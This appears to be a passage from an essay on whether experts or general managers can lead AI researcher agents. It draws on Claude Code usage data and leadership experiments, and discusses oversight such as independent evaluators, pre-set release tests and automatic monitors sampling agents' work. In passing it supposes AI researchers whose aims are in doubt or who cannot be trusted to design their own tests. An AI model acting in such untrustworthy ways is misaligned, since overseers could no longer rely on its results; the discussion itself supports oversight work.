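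Good leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation with their followers, but did not write more words. Both habits were associated with success in teams of people and teams of AI agents. A positive tone was associated with better results from human teams, but there was only weak evidence that it helped with AI agents. This fits the idea that the social side of leadership matters less when the subordinates are machines, but that finding out what they know matters just as much.

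The experiment did not test leaders whose AI agents outclassed them. The puzzles needed no outside knowledge, each had a correct answer, and the agents only had to share their clues, so a leader could understand everything they said. The strongest predictor of a team's score was the leader's skill at solving such puzzles alone, partly because the leader worked out the final answer. When an AI researcher designs an experiment, runs it and interprets the result, its leader needs to draw out information and tell whether the interpretation is right.

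### Can people without expertise direct AI researchers?

People who know little about a task get less from AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In an average session, the person made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

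Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, regardless of whether the person could program. An accountant who had never written code but knew exactly which rules a script had to follow would count as an expert. Anthropic then compared sessions that matched in type of work, value, month and subject, and whose users had similar occupations.

| Outcome | Novice | More experienced users |
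|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Success with firm evidence after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Giving up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

In the Claude Code data, expertise mattered a great deal when something went wrong, as we would expect if its main use is to work out what the agent has misunderstood. But most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to have been nearly enough for the everyday tasks in that data. In American economics departments, by contrast, a head's citations still predicted improvement even among heads cited well above the average.

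The figures may exaggerate the value of expertise, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user whose session went badly for other reasons might have received more corrections and so looked like a novice. Anthropic also could not tell whether people later used the code.

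These results make it harder to dismiss the view that non-experts cannot direct AI researchers. The view is even more plausible for research, where a failed experiment may produce no error message and passing a test may prove little. The consequences can also be worse than an afternoon lost on a spreadsheet, because a novice who wrongly believes that a safety method works may not find out until the laboratory has released a system that depends on it.

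Even so, the claim is too sweeping. Some novices succeeded, and Chen and colleagues' AI researchers needed little human guidance once they had good measures of success. Some decisions also depend less on technical knowledge than on values, such as which disease to study first or how much risk to accept. The strongest objection is that if AI researchers become as superior to people as chess engines are, a human expert may have little advantage over an intelligent outsider in choosing experiments. A chess grandmaster is far better than a beginner, but either would usually make a modern engine's play worse by overruling it. The expert might still be better at understanding an AI researcher's explanations, which would matter whenever its aims were in doubt.

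### Is good management enough?

Critics of managerialism may underestimate the case for general managers. In the Essex experiment by Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, the managers who contributed most tended to be good at allocating resources and solving unfamiliar problems, and a director of thousands of AI researchers will need both skills. Good leaders of people also led AI agents well. In the Claude Code data, managers' coding sessions showed firm evidence of success slightly more often than software engineers' sessions did.

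That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which its measure counts as evidence of success. The managers were also probably working on problems from their own jobs, so many may have known the subject well.

In all these cases the manager could get the missing knowledge elsewhere. Chile's managers had doctors, the leaders in the fish puzzle could ask for every clue they needed, and people who use a coding agent can often run the program to see whether it works. Suppose instead that 40 AI researchers recommend one safety method and two recommend another. A good manager will notice the disagreement, question both sides and order an independent test before choosing. But someone has to design a test that can distinguish between the two methods, and the manager cannot. Asking the AI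 researchers to design it would help only if they were already trustworthy.

A manager with no scientific training can still prevent serious mistakes by insisting that the people who build a system do not also approve it, and that the laboratory decides in advance which test results would stop a release and keeps to that decision as the deadline approaches. Once OpenAI had the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, a competent executive who could not train a model could have decided to shelve it. But that executive would probably not have known which tests to run or whether they were good enough.

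### Experts who can manage, and deputies who can be trusted

Human experts with management skill avoid the worst weaknesses of both alternatives, because they can notice that a test is missing and get a large organisation to run it. The evidence on human organisations also favours such leaders, though not conclusively. Goodall wants leaders with both kinds of skill, and the Chilean doctors with management training did at least as well as anyone. The Claude Code results suggest that such leaders need not be the best in their field, which makes them easier to find.

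A leader without the expertise can rely on deputies who have it, much as Chile's non-doctors did. The leader still has to choose the deputies, but can check human experts' track records and reputations and consult their rivals. Deputies who work for the company may hesitate to say that its next product is unsafe, while outside experts have less to lose by saying so. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. How much this helps will depend on whether they can publish what they find, and Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report gives some reason to doubt that they can.

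Experts in either role will struggle to keep up with the number of agents. If one expert can closely follow the work of ten agents, a laboratory with 30,000 agents would need 3,000 experts. In practice, experts will have to check samples of the work and design automatic monitors to check the rest. This requires a good sense of where research goes wrong more than the ability to do every step of it.

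AI researchers may also outclass the experts. A scientist who can check every result in the laboratory today may be able to check only half of them in two years, and may not realise which half. Past success could even make such a leader overconfident. The case for expert leaders is therefore strongest now, while people still judge research better than the agents do, and weaker once they do not.

Laboratories may also run short of experts. People usually learn to judge research by doing it under someone who points out their mistakes. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The company was also growing quickly and changing its structure, so its study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. But if AI agents take over the work beginners used to train on, fewer people will develop the judgement needed to direct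 those agents. A laboratory that wants expert deputies in ten years may have to keep giving junior researchers work that an AI system could do more cheaply.
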